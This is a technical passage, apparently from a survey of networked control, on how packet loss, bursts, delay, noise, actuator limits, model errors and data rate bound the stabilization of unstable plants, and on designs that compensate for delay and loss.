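In other cases the limit can be lower, because a single measurement may reveal only part of the state. Take an oscillation that grows by a factor of λ per sample, observed four times per cycle by a sensor that measures only position. The oscillation is described by two numbers, one revealed by even-numbered samples and the other by odd-numbered samples, so each can be transmitted only once every two steps. Its squared error grows by a factor of λ⁴ in that time, and the limit becomes p < 1/λ⁴. For λ = 1.2 the controller can then lose only 48 per cent of packets instead of 69. Park and Sahai, in *Intermittent Kalman Filtering*, call such patterns eigenvalue cycles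 and show that randomly varying the sampling times breaks the cycles and restores the limit of 1/λ².

A sensor with its own processor can send its current estimate of the whole state instead of raw measurements. The estimate contains everything useful from the earlier measurements, so a single delivery makes up for all the losses before it. Xu and Hespanha proved the theorem for this arrangement, and Hespanha and colleagues give it. The arrangement requires a processor at the sensor and, usually, larger packets.

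The same theorem gives a limit of 1/λᵐ for the average m-th power of the error, when m is at least 2. Higher powers give more weight to rare, very large errors, so their averages become infinite at lower loss rates. The table gives the limits for the one-variable plant, including 1/λ for the average absolute deviation, which follows from the same sum.

| Growth per step (λ) | Average absolute deviation | Average square | Average fourth power |
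|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) objects to the word "critical" for this reason. The average squared error of a plant with λ = 1.2 becomes infinite at 69 per cent packet loss, but the plant's behaviour does not change abruptly there. At 75 per cent loss, its average error is still finite.

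### Bounded averages and certain failure

*Almost Sure Nonobservability and Unstabilizability of Unstable Noisy Linear Plants* (Matveev and Savkin, 2005) proves a theorem that seems to contradict the results above. Suppose an unstable plant is subject to random disturbances, and its network loses each packet with at least some fixed probability, regardless of what has happened before. Then the plant's deviation almost surely exceeds every bound eventually. No controller can prevent this, even one that remembers all past data and knows in advance which packets will be lost. The theorem holds for arbitrarily small disturbances and any loss probability above zero, and it also covers marginally stable plants such as the integrator.

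The proof uses the fact that packet losses eventually occur in runs of every length. During a run, the controller receives nothing, so its commands cannot depend on the disturbances that occur in that time. The plant accumulates or amplifies these disturbances, so the range of possible states widens. Whatever commands the controller sends, the probability that the state is within a fixed distance of zero at the end of the run tends to zero as the run gets longer.

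The result corrected a theorem by Tatikonda and Mitter, which Matveev and Savkin showed to be false in *Comments on "Control over noisy channels" and relevant negative results* (2005). Tatikonda and Mitter acknowledged the mistake in their *Authors' reply* (2005) and added that Anant Sahai's 2001 thesis already contained a counterexample. They noted that the stronger kind of stability is possible without disturbances, but that only a weaker kind, such as a bounded average, is possible with them.

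The two results are compatible because very large deviations are very rare. Suppose λ = 1.2 and no disturbance exceeds 0.01. Even if every disturbance is as large as possible and has the same sign, the deviation cannot pass 1 until the network has lost 16 packets in a row. At ten packets a second, the first such run takes about 35 million years on average if the loss probability is 10 per cent, and 3.6 hours if it is 50 per cent. Both loops are mean-square stable, since both probabilities are below 69 per cent, and both will almost surely exceed any bound eventually. For an engineer, the important difference between them is the waiting time, which neither theorem gives.

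The same reasoning explains the limits for the higher powers. Each additional loss in a row multiplies the probability of the run by p and the deviation by λ. The probability of a deviation larger than b therefore falls roughly as b^(−θ), with θ = ln(1/p)/ln λ. For λ = 1.2 and p = 0.5, θ is about 3.8, so a deviation ten times as large is about 6,300 times as rare. The average of the m-th power is finite only if m is less than θ, which is equivalent to p < 1/λᵐ. In this loop the average square and the average cube are finite, but the average fourth power is not.

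Even when the loss probability is above the critical value, each delivery in the one-variable plant still brings the deviation back to the size of a single disturbance, so the error does not simply keep growing. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura proved in *Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* that, under certain conditions, the filter's uncertainty settles into a fixed probability distribution, though the average of that distribution can be infinite.

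All these theorems assume that the actuators are strong enough to undo any deviation. With limited actuators, an unstable plant can deviate too far to recover, so Matveev and Savkin's theorem implies that the loop will eventually fail permanently, whatever the average squared deviation. The conclusion changes if the number of successive losses has an upper limit, as Matveev and Savkin point out. With at most five losses in a row, the deviation in the example cannot exceed 0.1.

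### Bursts

So far each loss has been independent of the one before. On real links, losses come in bursts, because congestion or an obstruction usually lasts for several packets (Dutta, Singh and Bhatnagar, 2026, *Optimal Scheduling for Remote State Estimation over Hybrid Channels*). The usual model is the Gilbert–Elliott channel, which has a good state that delivers every packet and a bad state that loses every packet. At each step, a channel in the bad state returns to the good state with probability s, so a burst lasts 1/s packets on average.

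The earlier calculation needs only one change. Once a burst has begun, the chance that it continues for another step is 1 − s instead of p, and the average squared error stays bounded if

λ²(1 − s) < 1

For λ = 1.2, this condition requires bursts to last less than about 3.3 packets on average. The condition does not include the average loss rate, which also depends on how often bursts begin. How often they begin affects the size of the average error but not whether it is finite.

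| Link | Average loss | Mean burst length | λ²(1 − s) for λ = 1.2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | 10% | 1.1 | 0.14 | Bounded |
| Independent losses | 60% | 2.5 | 0.86 | Bounded |
| Short bursts | 10% | 3 | 0.96 | Bounded |
| Long bursts | 10% | 10 | 1.30 | Unbounded |
| Rare long bursts | 1% | 10 | 1.30 | Unbounded |

The link that loses 1 per cent of its packets fails the test, even though the one that loses 60 per cent passes. The integrator showed the reverse, because grouping the deliveries made its loop stable. The integrator's deviation grows only in proportion to the length of the gap, so a block of deliveries can easily make up for it, whereas an unstable plant's deviation grows exponentially during a burst of losses.

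If the sensor sends raw measurements of only part of the state, how often bursts begin can also matter. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2014) proved in *Kalman Filtering over Gilbert-Elliott Channels* that a critical curve then replaces the single critical probability. The curve relates the channel's failure rate to its recovery rate, and the average squared error is bounded below the curve and unbounded above it.

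Engineers who measure only the average loss rate can therefore reach the wrong conclusion about stability. In *Optimal control over Markovian wireless communication channels under generalized packet dropout compensation*, Zacchia Lun, Smarra and D'Innocenzo (2025) warn that models with independent losses can lead to this mistake, and they consider even two channel states too few for many wireless links. Their model allows any number of states, each with its own loss probability. The receiver reports the channel's state after each transmission, and the controller uses the report to choose its gain. A controller that ignores these reports is simpler, but it cannot stabilise some plants that a controller using them can. They tested the method in simulations of a pendulum balanced over a wireless link.

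Bursts also weaken the usual protections against loss, such as sending each message twice. If each copy independently has an 80 per cent chance of being lost, both fail 64 per cent of the time. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026), which tests cooperating embodied AI agents under poor communication, includes a bursty channel whose bad state loses 95 per cent of messages, so two copies sent during that state both fail about 90 per cent of the time. At an average loss of 80 per cent, agents that sent redundant messages reached 21.9 per cent of their waypoints with independent losses and 17.5 per cent with bursts. Agents without redundancy reached 10.0 and 8.3 per cent. With only 30 episodes, differences this small may be partly due to chance. The effect of bursts may also be modest because a navigation task need not contain an unstable plant.

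Another protection is a buffer of planned commands at the plant. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) describes an actuator that works through the stored commands during a burst of losses and repeats the last one when the buffer runs out. If the buffer covers bursts of up to nine packets and 10 per cent of packets are lost independently, only one burst in a billion is longer than the buffer covers. On the link in the table that loses 10 per cent in long bursts, 39 per cent of bursts are longer.

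A second, more dependable link can help even if it is slower. Dutta and colleagues let a sensor choose at each step between a fast, bursty channel and one that always delivers after a fixed delay. The best choice depends on the current error and the last known state of the fast channel. If the fast channel is fairly reliable, the sensor should use it for large errors, which need quick correction. If the fast channel is very unreliable, the sensor should use the slow one for large errors, because the error would grow with each failed attempt on the fast one.

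## Limits that bind every controller

Most of the loops so far had a simple controller, which multiplies the latest measurement by a fixed gain. A more intelligent controller can tolerate much longer delays, but some limits remain however well it is designed. They come from noise, weak actuators, modelling errors and the network itself, and they are severe mainly for unstable plants. The simplest such plant is

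dx/dt = ax + u

with a positive growth rate a. Left alone, its deviation grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in every time constant of 1/a seconds.

### What prediction can do

Suppose that the controller has an exact model, the delay is constant and known, the actuators have unlimited strength, and no noise acts on the plant. Then no delay is too long. The present deviation is

x(t) = e^(aτ) x(t − τ) + ∫ e^(a(t−s)) u(s) ds, with s running from t − τ to t

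The controller issued every command in this formula, so it can calculate the present deviation exactly from a measurement τ seconds old. If it responds to the calculated deviation instead of the measured one, the loop behaves as if it had no delay, and any gain above a stabilizes it. A controller that multiplies the old measurement by a fixed gain can stabilize this plant only if aτ is below 1.

The same method works for every linear plant with a known constant delay. Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, also shows that every controller that stabilizes such a plant can be rewritten as one that compensates for the delay by prediction. But prediction does not undo the growth during the delay. With a = 1 and τ = 3, a deviation of 1 grows to about 20 before the first command takes effect.

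### Noise that no one could have predicted

Now add random noise of intensity σ² to the plant:

dx/dt = ax + u + noise

A measurement τ seconds old contains no information about the noise that has acted since. The noise from s seconds ago has meanwhile grown by a factor of e^(as), so it contributes σ²e^(2as) to the variance of the prediction error. Adding up these contributions from s = 0 to s = τ gives

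σ²(e^(2aτ) − 1) / (2a)

No estimate based on data τ seconds old can have a smaller error variance. With a = 1 and σ² = 1, the minimum is 3.2 for a delay of one second, 26.8 for two seconds and 201 for three. The variance of the plant's deviation cannot be smaller either, because every command that has taken effect was based on data at least τ seconds old. At a delay of three seconds, the typical deviation is therefore at least 14, even with a perfect model and unlimited computing power.

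The formula assumes white noise, whose past values don't help predict future ones, and a perfect last measurement. Any error in that measurement also grows, so an error variance of 0.01 adds another 4 to the minimum at three seconds. In the Kalman filter that Hespanha and colleagues describe, the error grows the same way, one step at a time. At each step without a new measurement, the error variance P of a one-variable estimate becomes λ²P + R, where λ is the growth factor per step and R is the variance of the new disturbance.

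A better model lowers σ² if part of the apparent noise turns out to be predictable, but this helps little compared with shortening the delay. For delays longer than about one time constant, cutting σ² to a tenth compensates for only 1.15 time constants of extra delay.

### How long a correction remains possible

Actuators also have limited strength. If no command can exceed U, the strongest correction changes the deviation at a rate of ax − U, which is negative only while x is below U/a. A deviation that starts at x₀ and grows unchecked reaches the limit after

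T = (1/a) ln(U / (a·x₀))

This is the useful control window for the plant. With a = 1, U = 1 and x₀ = 0.01, it lasts 4.6 seconds.

| Case | Window (seconds) |
|---|---|
| a = 1, U = 1, x₀ = 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Deviation spotted at half the size | 5.30 |
| Actuator twice as strong | 5.30 |
| Actuator ten times as strong | 6.91 |
| Growth rate twice as high | 1.96 |
| Steady outside push of 0.1 in the wrong direction | 2.21 |

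Earlier detection and stronger actuators affect only the logarithm, so halving the deviation at detection or doubling the actuator's strength adds 0.69 seconds each time. The growth rate also appears outside the logarithm, so doubling it cuts the window by more than half. The last row uses a slightly longer formula, T = (1/a) ln(U / (a·x₀ + W)), where W is the strength of the push. A push with a tenth of the actuator's strength halves the window, because it enlarges the deviation during the wait and uses up part of the correction.

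A correction that starts near the end of the window takes much longer to work. In the first case of the table, full-strength correction brings the deviation back to zero in 0.8 seconds if it starts at 4 seconds, in 2.3 seconds if it starts at 4.5, and in more than five seconds if it starts at 4.6. If the deviation does lasting harm at some value below U/a, that value replaces U/a in the formula, and the window is shorter.

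Limits on an actuator's speed have a similar effect. Stein simulated the controller of the X-29, an experimental aircraft that is unstable in flight, and limited how fast the control surfaces could move. The simulated aircraft responded normally to small pilot commands. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and slightly larger ones still made the aircraft diverge.

*Control Limitations for Unstable Plants* (Skogestad, Havre and Larsson, 2002) points out that noise and weak actuators together can make a plant impossible to stabilize, even without a large initial deviation. Stabilizing an unstable plant requires a minimum amount of control activity, and noise or disturbances can push the required commands beyond what the actuators can deliver. In the example with a three-second delay and a typical deviation of at least 14, an actuator with U = 14 could not keep the plant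 stable for long.

### Errors in the model

A predictor has to multiply an old measurement by *e*^(*aτ*), so a small error in *a* becomes a larger error in the prediction. If the controller overestimates *a* by 10 per cent and predicts three time constants ahead, its prediction is too large by a factor of *e*^0.3, or 35 per cent. One time constant ahead, the error would be about 11 per cent.

Errors of this size can make the loop unstable. Suppose that a = 1 and τ = 3, and that the controller measures a deviation of 1, prepares a single sharp correction, and waits for it to act before measuring again. By the time the correction arrives, the deviation is 20.1. A controller that overestimates a by 10 per cent prepares a correction of 27.1, which leaves a deviation of −7.0. One that underestimates a by 10 per cent prepares 14.9, which leaves 5.2. Either way, the deviation is several times larger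 than when it was measured, and the next round multiplies it again. For the deviation to shrink, the correction must be accurate to within 1 part in 20.1, or 5 per cent, so the controller must know a to within about 1.6 per cent. A controller that updates its prediction continuously and applies a constant gain tolerates more error, but it too becomes unstable when the error in a exceeds 6 or 7 per cent.

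The 5 per cent figure also follows from a more general theorem, which covers every linear controller whose rule does not change over time. At some frequency, the loop must multiply the sensor noise it passes on to the plant by at least e^(aτ). A relative modelling error of one over the multiplier at that frequency is enough to destabilize the loop. At three time constants of delay the multiplier is at least 20, so under every such controller some modelling errors of 5 per cent destabilize the loop. At 0.3 time constants the minimum is 1.35, and the theorem does not rule out a controller that tolerates errors of up to 74 per cent.

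### Growth rate times delay

The product aτ therefore determines how fragile the loop is. Conventional design, without a predictor, limits aτ much more strictly. The crossover frequency ω is the frequency at which a signal that travels once round the loop returns with its original strength. At this frequency, the plant's instability adds a lag of 2 arctan(a/ω), and the delay adds a lag of ωτ. A faster loop reduces the first lag but increases the second. The two lags must total less than half a cycle, or π, which is impossible at any frequency if aτ is 2 or more.

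A practical loop cannot use the whole half-cycle. Engineers usually keep about an eighth of a cycle as a safety margin, and the lag from the loop's falling response at high frequencies uses about another eighth. The remaining quarter-cycle is enough only if aτ is below about 0.33. For a one-metre stick balanced on the hand, a is 3.1 per second, so a design with this safety margin needs a delay τ below about 0.1 seconds.

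A predictor can exceed both limits if it knows the delay exactly. If the delay is uncertain, the limit of 2 returns. Whether any such limit existed was once an open question, which appeared in a book of unsolved problems in control. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, settled it for linear plants with one input and one output. They considered a fixed linear controller that must keep the plant stable for every constant delay from zero up to some maximum. If the plant has a growth rate a, that maximum is always less than

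2/a

For the one-metre stick, this limit is 0.64 seconds. If the plant has no other instability and does not at first respond in the wrong direction, a controller can come as close to 2/a as the designer likes. But Mirkin warns that such controllers tend to have a crossover frequency close to zero, which makes little engineering sense. Plants that at first respond in the wrong direction have a lower limit, and for some the limit is close to zero.

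The theorem applies only to controllers with a fixed rule. If the rule may vary periodically, a linear controller can tolerate any uncertain delay. Mirkin considers the known method for doing this impractical because it relies on estimating the state and its future value in a finite time.

### Stein and the X-29

In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, given in 1989 and published in 2003, Stein argued that mathematical design tools were hiding limits of this kind from the engineers who used them. The argument rests on a law that Hendrik Bode discovered. At each frequency, the sensitivity S is the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance. Feedback helps where |S| is below one and does harm where it is above one. Over all frequencies,

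∫ ln|S| dω = π × (sum of the plant's growth rates)

For a stable plant with a stable controller, the right side is zero, so every improvement at one frequency causes an equal total deterioration at others. Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but not get rid of it. For an unstable plant, the total deterioration is always greater than the improvement.

The whole trade-off must fit below a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, because above it engineers can no longer predict how real hardware will respond. A designer therefore cannot spread the deterioration thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies. Spreading it evenly below the limit gives a sensitivity of e^(πa/Ω), where Ω is the available bandwidth. Stein puts the available bandwidth of a person balancing a stick at about 2 hertz, or 12.6 radians per second. A one-metre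 stick then has a sensitivity of at least 2.2, a 25-centimetre stick 4.8 and a 10-centimetre stick 12. At values this high, minor imperfections are enough to make the loop unstable.

The X-29 had forward-swept wings and was slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, where the instability improved its performance. At subsonic speeds the instability was much stronger, with a growth rate of up to 6 per second. Flying the aircraft by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick. Its sensors worked well up to 120 radians per second and its actuators up to about 70, but the computers' sampling rate and fuselage bending limited the available bandwidth to about 40.

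The designers wanted good control up to 3 radians per second. With this added, the smallest possible peak sensitivity is

e^((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.75

This corresponds to a safety margin of at most about 35 degrees of lag, while the military specification required 45. Several teams using the best design software of the time had failed to find an acceptable controller, and the formula shows that none existed. By the same formula, a 45-degree margin would have required an available bandwidth of about 80 radians per second, twice what the aircraft had. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification, and it completed 374 test flights without incident. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate.

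The calculation assumes a linear loop with one input and one output. It covers every controller that stabilizes such a loop, so better software could not have solved the problem, only revealed it earlier.

### How many bits a controller needs

Even with strong actuators and a perfect model, a controller needs a minimum amount of information. Suppose it knows that the deviation lies somewhere in an interval of length L. If the deviation grows by a factor of λ per sample, the interval grows to λL. A message of R bits can then tell the controller which of 2^R equal parts contains the deviation. The uncertainty shrinks only if λ/2^R is below one, which means that R must exceed log₂λ. For a plant with several unstable modes (independent patterns of growth), the data-rate theorem requires

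R > sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable modes

bits per sample. In continuous time, according to Baillieul and Antsaklis, the requirement is 1.44 bits per second for each unit of growth rate. Several groups proved the theorem independently under different assumptions, following work by David Delchamps in the early 1990s.

Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example in which one bit per sample is enough. At each step the deviation grows by a factor of 1.5, and a disturbance shifts it by up to 0.5 in either direction. The sensor reports only whether the deviation is positive, and the controller subtracts 1.5 if it is and adds 1.5 if it is not. A deviation between 0 and 2 becomes a value between −0.5 and 3.5 before the correction, and between −2 and 2 after it. The same holds for negative deviations by symmetry, so a deviation that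 starts between −2 and 2 stays there. The minimum rate the theorem requires for this system is log₂1.5, or about 0.58 bits per sample. But control is poor close to the minimum rate, and Baillieul and Antsaklis note that the loop typically behaves chaotically there.

The required rate is tiny for a modern network. The X-29 would need about 8.7 bits per second, or one minimum-size Ethernet frame every 42 seconds. Between frames a disturbance could grow by a factor of more than 10^100, but the response would still be bounded in the theorem's sense, because the theorem assumes unlimited actuators and sets no limit on how large the deviation may become.

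The results on the minimum rate also depend on assumptions about the plant and the disturbance. *Linear Coding of LTI Sources Over Vector Gaussian Channels* (2026) states one version for linear plants with a single input, where the controller receives either the whole state or one output from a plant that does not at first respond in the wrong direction. According to *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026), the results also assume a known bound on the disturbance. Without such a bound, the paper's own method needs a somewhat higher rate, but careful coding can make the difference as small as desired. An unusually regular disturbance can lower the required rate. Sahai and Mitter mention a plant with λ = 4 that needs one bit per step instead of two because its disturbance is always exactly +1 or −1.

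Uncertainty in the model raises the required data rate. Suppose λ lies somewhere between 1.8 and 2.2, and the sensor divides the range from −1 to 1 into n equal parts and reports which one contains the deviation. If it reports an outermost part, the next deviation can lie anywhere in an interval of length 0.4 + 3.6/n. Fitting this interval into the original range, which has length 2, takes three parts, whereas two would be enough if λ were known to be exactly 2. If λ were uncertain by more than 1 in either direction, no number of parts would be enough unless the controller could estimate λ more precisely. In *Data Rate Limitations for Stabilization of Uncertain Systems over Lossy Channels*, Okano and Ishii (2012) derive conditions that combine this uncertainty with the data rate and the probability of packet loss.

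Nonlinear plants have no single version of the theorem, because keeping the state near a point, keeping it within a region and controlling it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the rate needed to keep an average cost bounded. The rate must exceed a quantity F that depends on the plant and the cost, and any rate above F + log(F + 3.4) + 2 is enough. If F is 10 bits, the bounds differ by less than 6 bits.

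### Bits that lose their value

The data-rate theorem assumes that every bit arrives correctly and on time. For unreliable channels, communication engineers use Shannon capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry bits with as few errors as desired. Reaching this rate may require the receiver to wait a long time before decoding a message, but the controller of an unstable plant cannot wait that long.

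Sahai and Mitter use an extreme example to show that Shannon capacity is the wrong measure. Their channel loses half of all messages at random, but a message that arrives can contain a number with unlimited precision, so the channel's capacity is infinite. Yet it cannot keep the average squared deviation bounded for the same plant, with λ = 1.5, that the one-bit channel controlled, because the loss rate is above this plant's critical loss probability of 44 per cent. The average absolute deviation does stay bounded, because the corresponding limit is 67 per cent. Whether the channel is good enough therefore depends on how heavily the engineer weights large deviations, which capacity does not account for.

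Their alternative is anytime capacity. The sender transmits R new bits at every step, and the receiver keeps revising its estimates of all the earlier ones. The channel has anytime reliability α at this rate if the probability of any remaining error in bits at least d steps old is at most

C × 2^(−αd)

for some constant C and every d. The α-anytime capacity is the highest rate at which this is possible. It can never exceed Shannon's capacity.

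To keep the average η-th power of the deviation bounded, the channel needs an anytime capacity of at least log₂λ at a reliability of

α = η log₂λ

A mistake in a bit d steps old has grown by a factor of λ^d, and its η-th power by λ^(ηd). To keep the average η-th power bounded, the probability that the mistake is still uncorrected must fall at least as fast as λ^(ηd) grows. For λ = 1.5, a bounded average square requires a reliability of 1.17, and a bounded average absolute deviation requires 0.58. On the channel that loses half its messages, the probability that old information is still missing halves with each step, so the reliability is 1, which meets only the second requirement.

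The theorem applies to a linear plant with one variable and a bounded disturbance. It allows the sensor and controller unlimited memory and any method of coding, so a better code cannot overcome the limit. Conversely, sufficient anytime capacity guarantees that a stabilizing controller exists if the sensor has access to what the controller receives and the actuators have unlimited strength. The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* extends the results to plants with several unstable modes. Each mode may need its own rate and reliability, so it can make sense to protect the bits about the fastest-growing mode more strongly than the rest.

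Someone who only watches the plant needs much less from the channel than someone who controls it. Sahai and Mitter consider an observer who follows an already stabilized plant over a second channel, which again loses half its messages. The observer's average squared error stays bounded, although the same channel would be inadequate for the controller. This is because a controller's error enters the plant through its next command and grows there, while an observer's error doesn't affect the plant.

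### Plants that are not unstable

Most of these limits disappear or become mild if deviations do not grow by themselves. The table compares the unstable plant with an integrator (a = 0) and a stable plant (a < 0).

| Limit | Unstable | Integrator | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum error variance from data τ old | Grows as e^(2aτ) | σ²τ | Never above σ²/(2\|a\|) |
| Largest recoverable deviation | U/a | None | None |
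| Uncertain delay that one fixed controller can tolerate | Below 2/a | Any | Any |
| Smallest possible peak in the response to sensor noise | e^(aτ) | 1 | 0 |
| Minimum data rate, bits per second | 1.44a | Any rate above zero | 0 |

For the stable plant, the maximum of σ²/(2|a|) is the variance the plant would have with no control. A controller with very old data can always do nothing, so a stable plant needs no data and tolerates any delay. The integrator needs control, but the control can be late. Without disturbances, even a weak actuator can bring the integrator back from any deviation x₀, although this takes x₀/U seconds. Middleton and Miller prove that a suitable controller can make the integrator tolerate any uncertain delay, but the response is slow because the gain has to fall as the longest possible delay rises.

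An undamped oscillation falls between these cases. Its swings neither grow nor shrink, so it adds nothing to the minimum data rate. But a correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes in the wrong direction. Middleton and Miller show that no fixed linear controller can tolerate an uncertain delay of a full period or more.

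## Control designs that compensate for delay and loss

A controller with an exact model of the plant can compensate for any known constant delay. On a real network, the delay varies, the controller receives information about it late or never, and some messages are lost. Designs for these conditions differ mainly in where the model runs and what the actuator does while waiting for a message.

### Running the model forward

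Zhang and colleagues put the model in the controller. When a time-stamped measurement arrives, the controller calculates the sensor-to-controller delay, τₛ, and uses the prediction formula given earlier to run the model forward by that amount. It then applies its usual gain to the prediction.

In the earlier hand-worked example, with a gain of 1.2 and measurements one step old, the prediction is the old measurement plus the last command.

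| Step | Deviation | Measurement used | Previous command | Prediction | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1 | −1.2 | −0.2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.04 | −0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.048 |
| 4 | −0.008 | 0.04 | −0.048 | −0.008 | 0.0096 |

The growing swings are gone, and the deviations are the same as with fresh data. At step 2, where the simple controller pushed the wrong way, the predictor accounts for the first command having already moved the plant past zero. The model need not be very accurate here, because the loop stays stable as long as each command moves the plant between one third and 1.83 times as far as the model assumes. Unstable plants tolerate much less model error, as shown earlier.

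The method needs synchronized clocks and, in the version Zhang and colleagues analyse, a sensor delay shorter than one sampling period. To synchronize the clocks, the controller repeatedly requests the time from the plant's computer and keeps the reply with the shortest round trip, because a shorter round trip limits how large the clock error can be. If the sensors measure only part of the state, an estimator infers the rest. Zhang and colleagues prove that the estimator and the gain can be designed separately, and that the loop is stable if each design is stable by itself.

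The predictor cannot correct for the delay between the controller and the actuator, because that delay is still unknown when the controller computes the command. If measurements in the example are fresh but commands arrive one step late, the loop is again x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2x(k−1), and the swings grow. A controller that knew the command would arrive late could predict one step further ahead. But if it allows for a step of delay and the command takes effect at once, it counts each command twice, and the swings eventually double at every step. In the campus-network test of the method, this uncorrected delay accounted for the remaining difference from a loop without a network.

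### A model beside the actuator

Montestruque and Antsaklis, in *Model-Based Networked Control Systems* (2002), avoid the problem by placing the controller next to the actuator, so that only measurements cross the network. A model of the plant runs there too:

dx̂/dt = Âx̂ + B̂u, with u = −Kx̂

A measurement arrives every h seconds and resets the model's state x̂ to the true state x. Between measurements, the controller uses x̂ instead of holding the last measurement.

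Their stability test is exact if the updates are regular and the network delay is negligible. Write F = Â − B̂K for the controlled model and E = (A − BK) − F for its difference from the controlled plant. The loop is stable if and only if every eigenvalue of

e^(Fh) + e^(Ah) ∫ e^(−As) E e^(Fs) ds, with s running from 0 to h

has magnitude below one. The first term is the change that the model predicts over one update period, and the second corrects it for the model's error. With an exact model the second term vanishes, and the loop is stable however rarely the updates arrive.

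For the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u with a gain of 2, holding the last measurement stabilizes the plant only for update periods below 1.10 seconds. The table shows the test results for a model whose only error is its growth rate.

| Update period (seconds) | Holding the last measurement | Growth rates in the model that keep the loop stable (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stable | About 0 to 2.2 |
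| 2 | Unstable | 0.71 to 1.30 |
| 3 | Unstable | 0.90 to 1.10 |

Even a poor model can therefore help if updates are frequent enough. Montestruque and Antsaklis show this with a frictionless mass. With a hold, the loop is stable only for update periods below one second. At exactly one second, they replaced the hold with a model whose coefficients they had perturbed at random until it barely resembled the plant, and the loop was stable. It settled in about 16 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the hold at twice the update rate.

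### Making the delay constant

A Smith predictor, which is designed for one fixed delay, needs neither time stamps nor a controller beside the actuator, but it performs badly if the delay varies. A buffer at the receiver can remove the variation, but only by delaying every message as long as the slowest one.

Alldredge, Branicky and Liberatore simulated this trade-off in *Play-Back Buffers in Networked Control Systems* (2008). Their controller attaches a play-back time to each command, and the actuator stores the command until then. They compared a buffered Smith predictor, which had an exact model, against an ordinary controller, which acted on every message at once and had gains tuned to the delays. The plant was stable, with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, and they measured the total error after a change in the desired value.

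When the delays were spread evenly between their minimum and maximum, the buffered controller performed better at every setting. When seven-eighths of the delays fell in the lower half of the range, it began to perform worse if the minimum delay was short and the range wide, because it was waiting for rare late arrivals. Its advantage also grew with the length of a constant delay, so part of that advantage came from the predictor rather than the buffer.

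A shorter buffer can avoid much of the waiting. In the simulations with a bounded range of delays, the best buffer covered about 98 per cent of the delays. A much shorter buffer is risky because, when a command arrives late, the previous, forceful command stays in use too long and drives the plant far past its target. With a 50-millisecond buffer, a normal response has a total error of about 0.055. If a command arrives after 60 milliseconds at the worst moment, just after the desired value has changed, the error rises to 0.137, and after 100 milliseconds it is 0.402. Alldredge and colleagues also tried lower gains, which allowed a slightly shorter buffer but did not improve the overall result. They did not test model errors, disturbances or sensor noise, any of which could favour lower gains.

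### Sending a schedule of commands

The buffer of planned commands that protects against bursts of losses can also compensate for delay. If a list of commands arrives late, the actuator can skip the entries whose time has passed, so the actuator delay need not be known in advance.

Suppose the gain in the example is still 1.2, the measurements are fresh, and the network loses the commands sent at steps 2 and 3. The table compares a schedule with two simpler rules, one that repeats the last command and one that applies no command.

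| Step | Command packet | Hold last command | Apply zero | Follow schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrives | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Lost | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | Lost | −1.4 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | Arrives | −2.6 | −0.2 | −0.008 |
| 5 | Arrives | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |

The schedule sent at step 1 was −1.2, 0.24, −0.048 and so on, so the loop runs as if no packet had been lost. This holds only if the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant. If something pushes the plant at step 2, none of the three rules responds before step 4.

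Hespanha and colleagues describe a continuous version, called anticipative control. The controller estimates the plant's future state and uses it to compute a command signal for the whole interval until the next packet is due, then sends that signal in a single packet. If the plant model is correct, the gain can be chosen as though there were no delay, and the loop is stable if the estimation error decays to zero. The estimator must still compensate for the total delay from the sensor, the actuator, the sending interval and any lost measurements. The theorem assumes a constant actuator delay and no lost command packets. To cover lost commands, the controller would have to predict further ahead.

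Long schedules of commands use little extra capacity on some networks. The smallest Ethernet frame has room for 23 commands of 16 bits each, while a DeviceNet packet holds only four. Chaillet and Bicchi similarly note that packet networks carry more data per message than a dedicated line of the same bandwidth, but deliver it later and less regularly. They propose a model-based scheme for nonlinear plants with unknown but bounded delays.

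### Gains that depend on the delay

Nilsson (1998) shows in *Real-Time Control Systems with Delays* that a controller designed for the average delay can fail. In one example, the controller for an inverted pendulum assumes a constant delay of half a sampling period. If the actual delay varies evenly between zero and a full period, the average is still half a period, but the loop becomes unstable for sampling periods above 0.785 of the pendulum's time constant.

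Nilsson's remedy is to choose the gain afresh for each measurement, according to its measured delay:

u(k) = −L(τₛ) [x(k) ; u(k−1)]

As in the step-matrix model, the state includes the previous command. An integrator with a sampling period of one second and no actuator delay shows how the gain depends on the delay. To remove a deviation of 1 by the next sample, with no previous command in force, the controller must apply a command of −1.25 if the measurement is 0.2 seconds late and −2 if it is 0.5 seconds late. The later command must be stronger because it has less time to act. A controller without information about the delay would need a more conservative gain.

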